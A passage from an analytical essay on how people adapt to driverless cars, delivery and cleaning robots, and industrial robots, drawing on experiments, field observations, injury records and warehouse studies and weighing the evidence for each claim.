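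The distances are also inconsistent. The paper gives a median of 12.10 metres for the smallest distance to the Waymo during each cut-in, which is larger than the gap it reports when the other vehicle entered the lane. Entering the lane is part of the cut-in, so the smallest distance can't be larger than that gap. Perhaps the program measured one distance between bumpers and the other between the centres of the vehicles. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the two-metre difference deserves less confidence than its statistical significance suggests.

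Waymo's recordings also have limits. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared them with helicopter video of driverless robotaxis in the Phoenix area in January 2023, and found that short following distances and abrupt braking were less common in Waymo's data. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames, which can remove sudden movements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between cities and years may also have contributed.

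All the driving in the dataset also dates from before 2021, so the 2026 analysis describes drivers who had little time to learn how a Waymo behaves. Drivers today might exploit that behaviour more, or might have stopped noticing the cars.

Other traffic studies are just as hard to interpret. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, used recordings from Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions where every car has to stop. Human drivers behaved more consistently towards the automated cars than towards each other. They also review several earlier studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than ordinary ones, though in one test only those who believed in the technology did so. Some researchers they cite doubt that such recordings show any change in behaviour, partly because automated cars record only the traffic around themselves.

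Drivers can also react in opposite ways, which an average may not show. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers said they sped up to merge ahead of automated cars, while others kept a larger distance or waited for the automated car to act first. Passengers may notice the bold drivers more. One robotaxi user interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". The car's caution inconveniences that passenger, but the remark doesn't show how often other cars cut in.

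### Why the methods disagree

People can exploit a car's caution only if they know about it. Şahin and colleagues told their players that the automated cars would stop, and Dommes and colleagues let participants see this for themselves. In Guerra's survey, respondents knew that driverless cars would stop but couldn't tell which cars were driverless. Someone who met an apparently empty car in 2016 had probably never seen one before. People may hesitate at first and become bolder as they learn how the cars behave, which could explain why the studies found different behaviour.

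The task that researchers give participants also affects the results. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) compared people who walked across a virtual street with people who only took steps at its edge to signal that they would cross. Those who didn't cross accepted significantly shorter gaps and reported less stress. Studies that measure intentions may therefore overstate how bold people would be. Walking across a virtual street is closer to real crossing, but participants still face no risk of being hit if they misjudge a gap.

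Road data record behaviour under real danger but leave out people who held back. The cut-in analysis includes every driver who moved in front of a Waymo, but not those who considered it and decided against it. If the gaps in front of Waymo cars differed from those in front of other cars, the accepted gaps would differ even if drivers treated every car alike. Researchers would also need to compare the gaps that drivers refused.

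### Ng's request to pedestrians

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that pedestrians should help driverless cars by behaving more predictably. "Please be lawful and please be considerate," he told the Los Angeles Times, a few months after an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. He pointed out that people had learned not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully near school buses. Ng ran a fund that invested in Drive.AI, a driverless-car company his wife had co-founded.

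The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that driverless cars had been promised to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng had added the condition that everyone change their behaviour. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that if the cars were safe only when people were kept away from them, the same was already true of trains. Streetsblog NYC's *self driving car makes prepare to blame jaywalkers* (2018) objected to a similar suggestion from the GHSA, an American highway safety association, that "new public outreach or even enforcement efforts" might be necessary. Uber and Waymo both said they wanted cars that could handle the world as it was.

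The experiments show that people adapt quickly to new vehicles, as Ng said they do. But they adapt to how the car behaves, and they learn to step out in front of a car that always stops, which is the opposite of what he wanted. His school-bus example also weakens his argument, because there the drivers adapt to the children. Robotaxis have since begun operating in ordinary city traffic without pedestrians first having to become more predictable. Asking people to be considerate would not have prevented the collisions in the French experiment either, since people were crossing after a car had given way to them.

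### Miller, Alter and a second jaywalking campaign

In August 2025, Andrew Miller complained in his newsletter, Changing Lanes, that driverless cars now worked well enough for people to exploit them. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* opens with an imagined man in Phoenix who crosses against the signal because he knows that a Waymo will stop. Miller argued that such behaviour would spread until it delayed passengers, buses and ambulances, and he considered four possible responses.

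Cities could let people delay robotaxis, but Miller thought this would slowly paralyse traffic. They could use the robotaxis' cameras to identify and fine offenders, but he expected Western voters to refuse that much surveillance. They could separate the traffic, with some roads reserved for automated vehicles and slow streets elsewhere, but he thought building these roads would take too long. He preferred social norms that would make delaying a robotaxi as shameful as smoking in a restaurant. A robotaxi could sound an alarm to draw attention to the offender, or a remote operator could scold them over a loudspeaker.

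In the pizza game, people who were sure that a car would stop stepped out far more often, which is good evidence for part of Miller's claim. There is much less evidence for paralysis. In Guerra's survey, wide roads, fast traffic and bad light discouraged jaywalking even when every car was driverless, so people may continue to stay off the busiest roads. Miller is right to count the passengers' lost time, but a fair calculation would also include the time pedestrians save by not waiting.

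"Bullying" is also too broad a word for what the studies measured. Crossing in the pizza game was not illegal, and people on the Spanish crosswalk were using it as intended. The *Los Angeles Times* described pedestrians who repeatedly stepped in front of Waymo cars as a prank, which is closer to bullying, but it gave no figures.

The same game gives little support to Miller's preference for norms. Şahin and colleagues sometimes placed other characters beside the player. A police officer cut crossing from 38 to 16 per cent, even though the officer caught players only half the time. A mother and child who waited for all the cars to pass made almost no difference. In the trials where both kinds of car would stop, their presence made people less likely to cross in front of a human-driven car but not an automated one, which is where Miller would need the norm to work. This difference could be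 a fluke, since it was one of several comparisons. Most players also said that they would behave better near real children, and the game didn't test public shaming, which might work better than the mother's silent example.

When a man stepped out ahead of the player, the crossing rate rose to 74 per cent. He had already stopped the traffic, so players may have followed him because it was safe. Even so, one person exploiting a robotaxi might make it easier for others to cross and so spread the behaviour, as Miller fears.

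Guerra's survey supports Miller's view that enforcement is unpopular. Fewer than 15 per cent of respondents chose stricter jaywalking enforcement, and about 16 per cent chose fences or other barriers. Restrictions on the cars were more popular. Slightly over a third wanted to disable self-driving where there are many pedestrians, and about a quarter wanted driverless cars limited to 30 miles per hour on urban streets. Miller considers slower cars only as part of separation, and the survey didn't offer social norms as an option.

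Lloyd Alter, who writes about cities and the environment, responded with an essay asking whether robotaxis would bring "Jaywalking 2.0". According to Miller, Alter saw the complaint as a repeat of the 1920s campaign and predicted that any policy response would end with cities fencing off, criminalising or watching pedestrians. The comparison fits Miller's remedy fairly well, because an alarm that draws a street's attention to one pedestrian resembles the public ridicule that Los Angeles police used on jaywalkers in 1925.

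It is less accurate about enforcement. Miller saw some merit in enforcement but had called it politically impossible, partly because cities were relaxing their jaywalking laws. The car trade also funded the 1920s campaign, and Miller's essay is not evidence that robotaxi companies are organising anything similar.

Miller replied in March 2026 with *The Jaywalking Analogy Is Making Us Stupid*. He accepted that planning cities around cars had done damage, but argued that people now match any complaint about pedestrians to the history of jaywalking before asking whether the complaint is true. He has a point, because a claim can resemble motordom's and still be correct. Norton's history covers what businesses did to pedestrians a century ago, so it can't tell us how pedestrians treat Waymo cars.

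Miller also complained that Alter had ignored his evidence, but the original essay had little, relying on the imagined scene, a social media post and a television segment. The reply says that pedestrians in San Francisco had discovered they could exploit Waymo cars, whereas the original set its invented example in Phoenix and mentioned San Francisco for signs that people there already disapproved. A direct test would count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings. None of these experiments, surveys or traffic analyses did this.

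## Observations of robots and driverless cars in public places

Some researchers have followed working robots through streets and buildings, where people have their own errands and may pass the same robot every day. In experiments, by contrast, people know that someone is watching them, and most meet the machine only a few times. The observational studies are small, and the researchers usually chose which moments to describe.

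### Giving way in Seoul

Cheon and Shin spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul and reached the partial finding that people gave way to delivery robots and the robots rarely moved aside. The robots had been running for more than a year, so people were no longer reacting mainly to the novelty. Their fuller 2026 paper repeats the finding and calls the pattern "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots. It draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork, including interviews at 15 businesses and over 30 short conversations with people who shared the streets with the robots. It also describes two weeks in two districts, so it is probably a longer account of the same visits and not independent confirmation. Neither paper includes a count of encounters, so "rarely" could mean one time in ten or one in a hundred.

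It is also hard to know how much of the robots' behaviour came from their software. The company's field operators wore ordinary clothes to blend into the crowd and carried controllers that could change a robot's route or speed. They hid in nearby buildings when customers came to collect their food. If a robot kept going straight at a pedestrian, its software may have been responsible, or an operator may have decided not to step in.

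People who worked on the street often made room before a robot arrived. A cargo driver who had learned that two robots came past together at lunchtime moved a cart out of their way beforehand. A study that recorded only last-second sidesteps would have missed this. A security guard had also worked out that the robots couldn't see sideways and had trouble at corners.

The street workers didn't seem to resent the robots. Passers-by called the robots cute, but the workers used the word *giteukhada*, roughly "admirable", which older Koreans might use of a child who has run an errand. Office workers' opinions varied with the time of day. Some complained that the robot was in the way as they went out to lunch, and some patted it on the way back. The timing of a survey could therefore affect its results.

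### Accommodation work

Researchers use the term "accommodation work" for the unpaid effort of bystanders who step aside for a robot, wait for it or help it. Pelikan and colleagues argue that delivery robots get down a street because the people on it let them pass. They filmed one pedestrian interrupting a walk to press a crossing button for a robot. Others slowed down to stay behind a robot, according to the University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver*. Most people hardly looked at the robots.

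Small adjustments like these are easy to overlook. In *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, Reeves writes that earlier research had concentrated on "media-friendly moments", such as people rescuing robots from snow or vandalising them. People film and post such moments because they are unusual, so a collection of them can show that rescues and vandalism happen, but not how common they are.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

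Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, for six hours at a major European airport. Most passengers meet a robot only once, so unlike Seoul's street workers, they have no chance to learn how it behaves. Their paper, *Walking with Robots*, describes how the robots misread people's paths, the groups they were in and what they were using a place for.

In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall when they meet a robot. It would probably be out of their way in time if it kept moving, but it stops directly in their path, and they stop abruptly to avoid walking into it. Nobody moves for a few seconds. Then the couple go round it on one side and the mother and child on the other. Almost at once the robot starts again and heads into the mother and child's new path. The mother pulls the child along, nearly at a run, to get past,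 and the robot turns slightly towards them as they go. The couple look back and stare at it.

The robot didn't touch anyone. It probably stopped because people were close and started again because the floor ahead was clear, which is a reasonable way to avoid collisions. But the pedestrians mistook the stop for a signal that they could go.

The "halting problem" (unrelated to the one in computer science) occurs when a machine stops and people can't tell whether it is yielding or stuck. Brown and others had earlier found it in social media videos of self-driving cars, which seemed to wait for another car and then set off just as that car did. One possible cause is the freezing robot problem, in which the software finds no safe route, but a robot that stops for a good reason can confuse people just as much. Two pedestrians can usually settle who goes first with a glance, but *Robots Among Us*,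 a small observation study, points out that eye contact and body language are useless with a robot.

At an airport café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped, wiggled from side to side and stayed where it was while the second person made even more room. Then it turned and went round the queue, so the third person had to move too. Outside a busy toilet, a robot set off between a couple and their luggage, and they had to grab their bags. It then stopped in front of the toilet door.

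The airport cleaning robots treated the gaps between people as floor to clean, even when a person could have seen at a glance that those people were queueing or minding their bags. The robots also had no warning of sudden changes around them. One was cleaning around an empty gate when a plane arrived, and it got stuck among the passengers until the cleaning supervisor drove it away.

The researchers picked 40 noteworthy moments from six hours of video, then analysed 22 shorter clips in detail. They chose to publish the clips that showed the robots' behaviour most clearly, so the clips are good evidence of how such trouble unfolds but not of how often it happens. The researchers themselves report that the robots mostly avoided collisions and that the delays were short. The robots also saved the cleaners time, although the cleaners had to supervise them and sometimes clean the same floor again.

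The cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. This separates robots and passengers by time instead of by fences, and it relieves passengers of most of the burden with few drawbacks. A company delivering lunch can't do the same, because its robots have to run in the middle of the day.

### Stuck robots and unpaid help

Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, used observation, their own experiences and online posts to study passers-by who freed delivery robots from snow in Tallinn. They suggest that people may have helped partly because the robots seemed cute and useful. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that a police officer went to help a robot stuck at a crossing, but it freed itself just then, and the police stopped the traffic for it. The police then asked the public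 to "be humane towards the robots, too".

Researchers saw similar help in Pittsburgh, where the city tested small delivery robots from the company Kiwibot between June and December 2021. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 hours of watching them. One woman studied a trapped robot for a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it free and walked off smiling. A construction worker raised a tube lying across the pavement so that a robot could pass underneath. Another woman, on the phone, nudged a robot out of a grate with her foot after it sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". Not everyone helped, and one man photographed his dog in front of a stuck robot.

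Almost none of these robots were delivering anything. During the pilot, residents placed nine orders, and Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters with pedestrians. People on the street could not tell the difference and made room for the robots either way. Simulating orders was reasonable for a test, but as a result the pilot provides evidence of some of the burdens on bystanders and hardly any of the benefits to customers.

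Some people commenting online about the Tallinn robots complained that helpers were giving delivery companies free labour. In Pittsburgh, Kiwibot sometimes had to send an employee to free a stuck robot, so a passer-by who got there first saved the company some work. But the help was voluntary and took seconds, and several helpers clearly enjoyed it. People also push strangers' cars out of snow without expecting to be paid.

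A passer-by who helps a stuck robot is doing the company a favour if it employs enough people to rescue its robots anyway. But if the company employs fewer people because it counts on this help, the public is replacing paid staff. Helping is also less voluntary when a stuck robot blocks the pavement, since moving it may be the only way to get past. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues accept that human help is a reasonable way to get robots out of trouble, but think a commercial service that partly relies on it raises ethical questions.

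Designers are looking for ways to get more of this help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes that robots ask for it playfully. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) tested a robot with a peephole where people could read what it was unsure about, such as a pile of leaves and a puddle ahead. In 27 of the 29 cases where somebody helped, they had looked through the peephole first. These cases include only people who helped, so they can't show how likely a passer-by is to stop.

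A clear request lets people help quickly and safely, but it can also put pressure on them. Weinberg and colleagues ask whether a robot that acts as if it were in danger would be manipulating passers-by. Cheon and Shin suggest requiring operators to publish how often people intervene, which might be one safeguard. If the figures included help from the public, they would show how much a company relied on it.

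### Who finds stepping aside hardest

In Pittsburgh, a woman's two small dogs were barking at a robot. She pulled them close and stepped into the road to get around it, and a cyclist had to swerve to avoid her. The dogs made stepping into the road riskier for her than it would have been for most people, and a wheelchair user might not have been able to do this.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of whom used wheelchairs. Ten worried about having no room to get past a robot. Five said they might back up and leave the pavement, but a wheelchair user may then be unable to get back on. Others mentioned going onto grass, where a wheelchair can sink after rain. Fourteen of the 15 reacted negatively to a picture of several robots on a pavement.

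Stopping can also cause problems, although most robot designers treat it as the safe choice. Three interviewees pointed out that a robot might stop in their path to let them pass. Someone walking can go round it with one extra step, but changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort, time and precise steering.

These were expectations, since the researchers showed people images and videos instead of real robots. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed one wheelchair user, who had just met a robot at a crossing and rated its safety five out of five. She had noticed that it stopped when something was in its way and waited until the way was clear, which avoids part of the halting problem. But she was only one person, she had a caretaker with her, and the city had mostly chosen wide pavements for the route. Her experience shows that a predictable robot can reassure a wheelchair user, but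 it doesn't show that the others were wrong to worry about narrow pavements.

At least one of their fears had already come true. During an earlier test in Pittsburgh, a robot stopped on a dropped kerb, the small ramp between road and pavement, and blocked a wheelchair user who needed the ramp to get out of the road. After she described this online, the company briefly withdrew the robot. Han and colleagues report that some people accused her of "whining" because she "was not hit by a car". Since nobody was hurt, the event would not appear in injury statistics.

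People with disabilities could also benefit from robots. Four in five of those interviewed were interested in robot deliveries but thought deliveries alone would not do enough for disabled people. Some preferred the idea of robots that clear snow.

Robots and wheelchair users also have trouble with some of the same streets. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022) describes a pilot in four American cities and counties in which broken pavements and speeding drivers hindered robots much as they hinder people. Kiwibot's mapping showed that much of Pittsburgh's Garfield neighbourhood was too difficult for the robots because its pavements were cracked, missing or obstructed. *Walking with Robots* notes that researchers have begun to score places for "robotability", or how suitable they are for robots. If a low score led a city to repair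 a pavement, wheelchair users would benefit too, but the city would also need to know how much room the robots leave for everyone else.

### Delivery robots as legal pedestrians

Pennsylvania had already authorised delivery robots when Pittsburgh tested them. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2021), the state passed the law in November 2020, and residents of Bloomfield, one of the test neighbourhoods, were raising concerns the following April. State laws can override local ones, so the city was partly preparing for robots it might not be able to refuse.

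The Pennsylvania law defines delivery robots as "pedestrians", which seems to give them the same rights as people on foot. That could help a robot at a crossing, where drivers have duties towards pedestrians. The definition doesn't by itself settle who goes first when a robot meets a person on the pavement, since both would be pedestrians. Weinberg and colleagues mention that it might also allow legal claims against property owners over pavements that a robot can't get through.

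According to Han and colleagues, the law allows robots to weigh up to 500 pounds unloaded and travel at up to 12 miles per hour. The robots in the Pittsburgh test weighed 34 pounds and had a top speed of about 4 miles per hour. Kinetic energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so a robot at the legal limits would have roughly 130 times as much as one in the test. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the largest machines the law permits.

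Even for small robots, the test was too short to measure rare events. The researchers saw no collisions or near misses in 25 hours, but if robots hit something once every ten hours on average, an observer would have about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in that time. The full six-month record includes one collision with a vehicle, one with a seated café customer, and seven people who kicked a robot.

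Supporters of laws that give sidewalk robots the rights of pedestrians expected faster deliveries and fewer vans idling in traffic, according to Axios's *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). The main opponents were pedestrian and accessibility advocates and labour unions such as the Teamsters. The National Association of City Transportation Officials said that the robots "should be severely restricted if not banned outright".

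Stockholm has kept more control over delivery robots. Starship Technologies needed permission from both the national transport agency and the city to run Sweden's first unescorted delivery robots there, which it began doing in 2025. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, explain that Sweden classes the robots as motorised equipment, so the city could not use that classification to ban them from its narrowest streets without also banning motorbikes there. People in the project, which has Starship as a partner, saw a need for a new legal category for robots in public places.

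Moe and Andrews are more optimistic about existing rules. They argue that, without new "robot laws", city officials can already set clear rules for robots' behaviour, consult the public and release safety data. The Stockholm case suggests that this is only partly right. The city could use existing permits to decide whether to allow robots at all, but its vehicle categories were too broad for deciding which streets robots could use.

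### Waymo cars at a San Francisco crosswalk

Pedestrians' rights are much clearer at a crosswalk, but they still depend on what the driver does. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a December 2024 column by Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*. Fowler wrote that Waymo's driverless cars often failed to yield to him at a marked crosswalk on his own street in San Francisco. He would step into the crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop, and it would drive past. He recorded more than a dozen cars doing this in a week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that the company was putting its prediction above a law meant to protect him.

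The company's reply suggests that the software may have classified Fowler, who was waiting for the car to stop, as someone who wasn't going to cross. The same car might have stopped for someone who walked straight out. If so, Fowler's complaint is compatible with Andrew Miller's complaint eight months later that pedestrians were exploiting Waymo cars. Bold pedestrians would get across quickly, while hesitant ones, who may include many older people, would have to wait.

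More than a dozen cars failed to stop in a week, which is too many to be a single fault. The count doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers, because that would require counting the Waymo cars that did stop and watching ordinary traffic at the same crosswalk. Fowler also chose that crosswalk because he had a problem there.

A year later, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, would now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

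Most of Bindley's other evidence is anecdotal. One driver saw two Waymo cars weaving between lanes in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk. People who notice something odd are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these stories can't show how often the cars drive like this. Ludwick's statement is much stronger evidence that Waymo changed the cars on purpose, but his example was about a truck, so it is less clear how far the company reduced the cars' caution towards pedestrians.

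The maker of a driverless car can therefore change how cautiously it drives. Waymo had good reasons for some of the changes, since a car that waits behind a parked truck for several minutes delays everyone behind it. But Waymo also gains from faster trips, while any extra risk at a crosswalk falls on the pedestrian. At the time, police in California could not ticket a car without a driver, though Bindley reported that the law was about to change.

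What pedestrians have learned about driverless cars can also become outdated when the software is updated. The confidence that most people gained in the Spanish experiment could be dangerous if a company later made its cars less likely to stop. Schreiber did not guess that Waymo had changed the programming until the car had started to move.

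## Injury records and studies of workers alongside robots

Long before robots were used on pavements, factories protected workers from dangerous machines, mostly by keeping the two apart. Most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, as Murashov et al. point out. An arm that moves car parts will follow its programmed path even if somebody is in the way.

### Fences and the death of Robert Williams

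A robot cell is the fenced area in which a robot works. An interlock stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Where workers pass parts in and out, the cell may instead have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot if anything breaks one. Other cells have a stop zone, a strip of floor where a scanner or pressure mat detects feet and stops the robot. Before going in to make repairs, workers are supposed to lock the machine out, which means switching off the power and padlocking the switch so nobody can turn it back on.

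Separating workers from robots works well until a robot requires human intervention. The robot's cell also takes up floor space, and the employer loses some production every time the gate opens.

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan, died in January 1979 in a storage area where a robotic system fetched parts from high racks. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*, he had gone up to the third level to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says instead that he was fetching a part because the robot was too slow. In both accounts, he was there because the system was not working properly. The robot kept running, and nobody found him for another half hour.

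His family sued the system's maker, Litton, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanism and made no warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million, and Litton settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, saying Ford had promised to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out was on. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Litton in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), refusing to let it bypass the protection that workers' compensation law gives employers. That law makes employers pay fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and in return protects them from most lawsuits.

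Litton controlled the design, and Ford controlled the training and the access, so either might have been the cheapest cost avoider. The ruling left most of the cost with Litton, but the court added that Litton could have recovered the money if Ford had expressly agreed to pay in such a case. Coase thought that people could bargain to a sensible arrangement if bargaining were cheap. A robot maker and its customer are already negotiating a contract, but Williams had no part in the one between Litton and Ford.

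### Counts of robot-related deaths

Deaths like this are rare and hard to count. CDC (1985), a report by the American public health agency, called a man's death in 1984 the first documented case in the United States, although Williams had died more than five years earlier. The safeguard in the 1984 case was probably better at stopping people who wandered in by accident than people who meant to go in.

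Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. He confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the deaths, and in 32 of the 41 it hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle.

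Layne believes he missed some deaths because the census has no code for robots and many early descriptions were short. An earlier count by the same agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, was higher, at 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The lack of an agreed definition of a robot probably explains some of the difference.

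Even so, the trend looks fairly good. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Unless American factories were very unusual, the number of deaths per robot fell. The drop may have been larger than these counts show, since the later descriptions were more detailed and so easier to find in a search.

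A fence protects the many people who work near a robot, but the deaths show that risk remains for whoever has to go inside when it jams. That person may be hurrying because production has stopped. Layne thinks the best way to prevent such deaths is to make sure people respect the fence and shut the power off completely before any unusual job. Nonfatal injuries follow a different pattern, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analyses severe-injury reports to the federal safety agency OSHA, calls for guards that can detect a single hand or arm and for ways to prevent finger amputations after contact.

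### Collaborative robots and ISO 10218

Collaborative robots, or "cobots", work without a cage. They rely on programmed limits on their force and movement when people come near (Pietrykowski and Folster, 2019, *Boundary Crossings*). Cobots made up about a tenth of new robots worldwide in 2022, three times their share five years earlier.

One method is to keep a safe distance between the worker and the robot arm. Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm takes half a second to detect the worker and stop. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm is moving towards the worker at 1 metre per second, it could cover up to another 0.5 metres, so they must be at least 1.3 metres apart when that half second begins. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second cuts this distance to about 0.9 metres but also cuts output.

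The other method is to allow contact but make it harmless. Slowing an arm to a quarter of its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a sixteenth. Designers can also limit how hard the motors push, which matters most when a hand is trapped against a table. Both methods make the machine do most of the adapting, and the employer has to accept slower work.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, changed in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Its first part covers the robot itself and is mainly for manufacturers. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two new classes of robot with different safety requirements, a test of the maximum force that the smaller class can exert, and rules on cybersecurity, since a hacker who can change a robot's speed limit can hurt someone. The second part covers the robot's use in a particular place. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says this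 part now explicitly covers the robot's application (the tool it holds and the job it does) and the cell around it.

The standard also stopped using the term "collaborative robot" and now refers to collaborative applications, according to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment. This is sensible, because an arm that stops gently when it touches someone is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. An employer therefore can't make a workplace safe just by buying a robot sold as collaborative. Whoever sets up the job has to assess what the moving parts could touch, and an employer who later fits a different tool may have to repeat the assessment.

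### A factory's first robot

Argote, Goodman and Schkade (1983), in *The Human Side of Robotics*, examined how a robot changes a job beyond the physical risks that safety standards cover. They studied a non-union metalworking plant with about 1,000 employees that was installing its first robot, which loaded and unloaded two milling machines. They interviewed 37 workers in the robot's department two and a half months before the robot started, and 25 of them again two and a half months after.

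The workers liked robots in general but grew less optimistic about this one. Before it arrived, 11 per cent expected it to make accidents more likely. Afterwards, 29 per cent thought it had. More of them also came to think it had raised costs and lowered quality. The researchers did not check these opinions against company records.

The robot had three operators, one on each shift. They agreed that the work was less tiring now that the robot did the heavy lifting. But they had to program and watch it and keep an expensive machine running, and they reported more stress. They also talked less with other workers. One said "I'm isolated now" and blamed the concentration the job required. Before the robot started, people in the plant had wondered whether a quick operator could beat it. They later dropped the idea because the robot worked through lunch.

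Overall, the operators were about as satisfied as before. All three had volunteered, and they enjoyed the attention the new machine brought. The study covered only one robot and three operators, so it can't establish what usually happens, but it shows that a robot can make a job physically easier but harder in other ways. Interviews conducted only after the robot arrived would have missed how the operators' opinions changed.

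### Experiments on mutual adaptation

The operators had to adapt to a robot that could not adapt to them, but later researchers built robots that could. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (2017), Stefanos Nikolaidis, David Hsu and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a doorway. The pair can turn the table either of two ways, and the robot's software rates one as better. The robot tries that way first and estimates from the person's responses how willing they are to change. It continues if the person seems willing and switches if they insist on the other way. Teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the person, and people still trusted it.

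This is better than a machine that never adjusts, but it does not divide the adapting equally, because the robot steers the people who give way most easily into changing. Its designers also decide which way of turning the table counts as better. That hardly matters in the laboratory, but an employer could define "better" as faster.

In an earlier experiment, Nikolaidis and Julie Shah had people and robots swap roles during training, as human teams sometimes do, and the people then spent less time idle. Researchers usually count this as a success because waiting for a robot is dull and wastes time, but a few seconds of waiting may be the only rest for someone who has been lifting boxes for eight hours.

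### Faster work and fewer pauses

A robot can wear a worker out without ever hitting them. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case. In older warehouses, workers called pickers walked the shelves to find each item, sometimes covering 10 to 20 miles a day. In 2014 Amazon began using robots that carry racks of goods to workers, who stand at a station all day.

*Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (Reveal, 2020) found that pickers' targets rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400 with robots. At the highest target, a picker handles one item every 9 seconds instead of every 36. Pickers had spent much of those 36 seconds walking, which was tiring but gave their arms and back a rest from reaching and lifting. Kathleen Fagan, a doctor who inspected Amazon warehouses for OSHA, told Reveal that muscles can't recover when someone repeats one motion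 quickly without a break.

Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at an Amazon warehouse in Washington State, thought the robots were "so cool" at first. She soon wished she could go back to walking around the building. She no longer met her colleagues along the way, and standing for ten hours repeating the same movements was harder on her body.

Software also makes workers' pauses easier for managers to see. *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* (Anway) describes a timer that runs between scans. The system records long gaps as "time off task", and managers can discipline workers for them. In *Pain Points* (2023), a survey of Amazon warehouse workers by the UIC Center for Urban Economic Development, 41 per cent felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time. Of those, 53 per cent reported an injury and 78 per cent felt burned out, both higher rates than among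 other workers. The pressure may have caused some of the injuries, but workers already in pain may also feel more pressure.

None of this was an inevitable result of using robots. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers in 16 warehouses belonging to an American online retailer that he calls Sigma. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in the rest workers pulled carts by hand. The company sold the same goods from all of them and employed similar people. Productivity targets and actual productivity were no higher in the warehouses with robots. Workers with robots reported about the same physical strain as workers with carts.

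They still had worse jobs than cart workers. They reported less control over their tasks, less variety, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and more fear of losing their jobs. They were also less satisfied and more likely to want to leave. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said that pickers could be working with robots after an hour of instruction, whereas the older methods took several weeks to learn. Shorter training is convenient for new workers, but it also makes experienced workers easier to replace.

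Results were worst for people who worked at fixed stations while robots brought them shelves. People who walked around the building with a robot had more varied work and more support. Conveyors were about as bad as robots overall, so the problem may be less anything new about robots than machines controlling where people stand and when they can start the next task. Kowalski compared warehouses at one point in time, so he can't rule out that other differences between them explain the results. However, he found little sign that Sigma had put robots in warehouses where jobs were already worse.

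The Sigma and Amazon cases suggest that employers can decide whether to use robots separately from how fast people must work. Workers at both companies lost control over their work and contact with coworkers, but only Amazon's workers also had to meet a higher quota.

### Injury rates at Amazon

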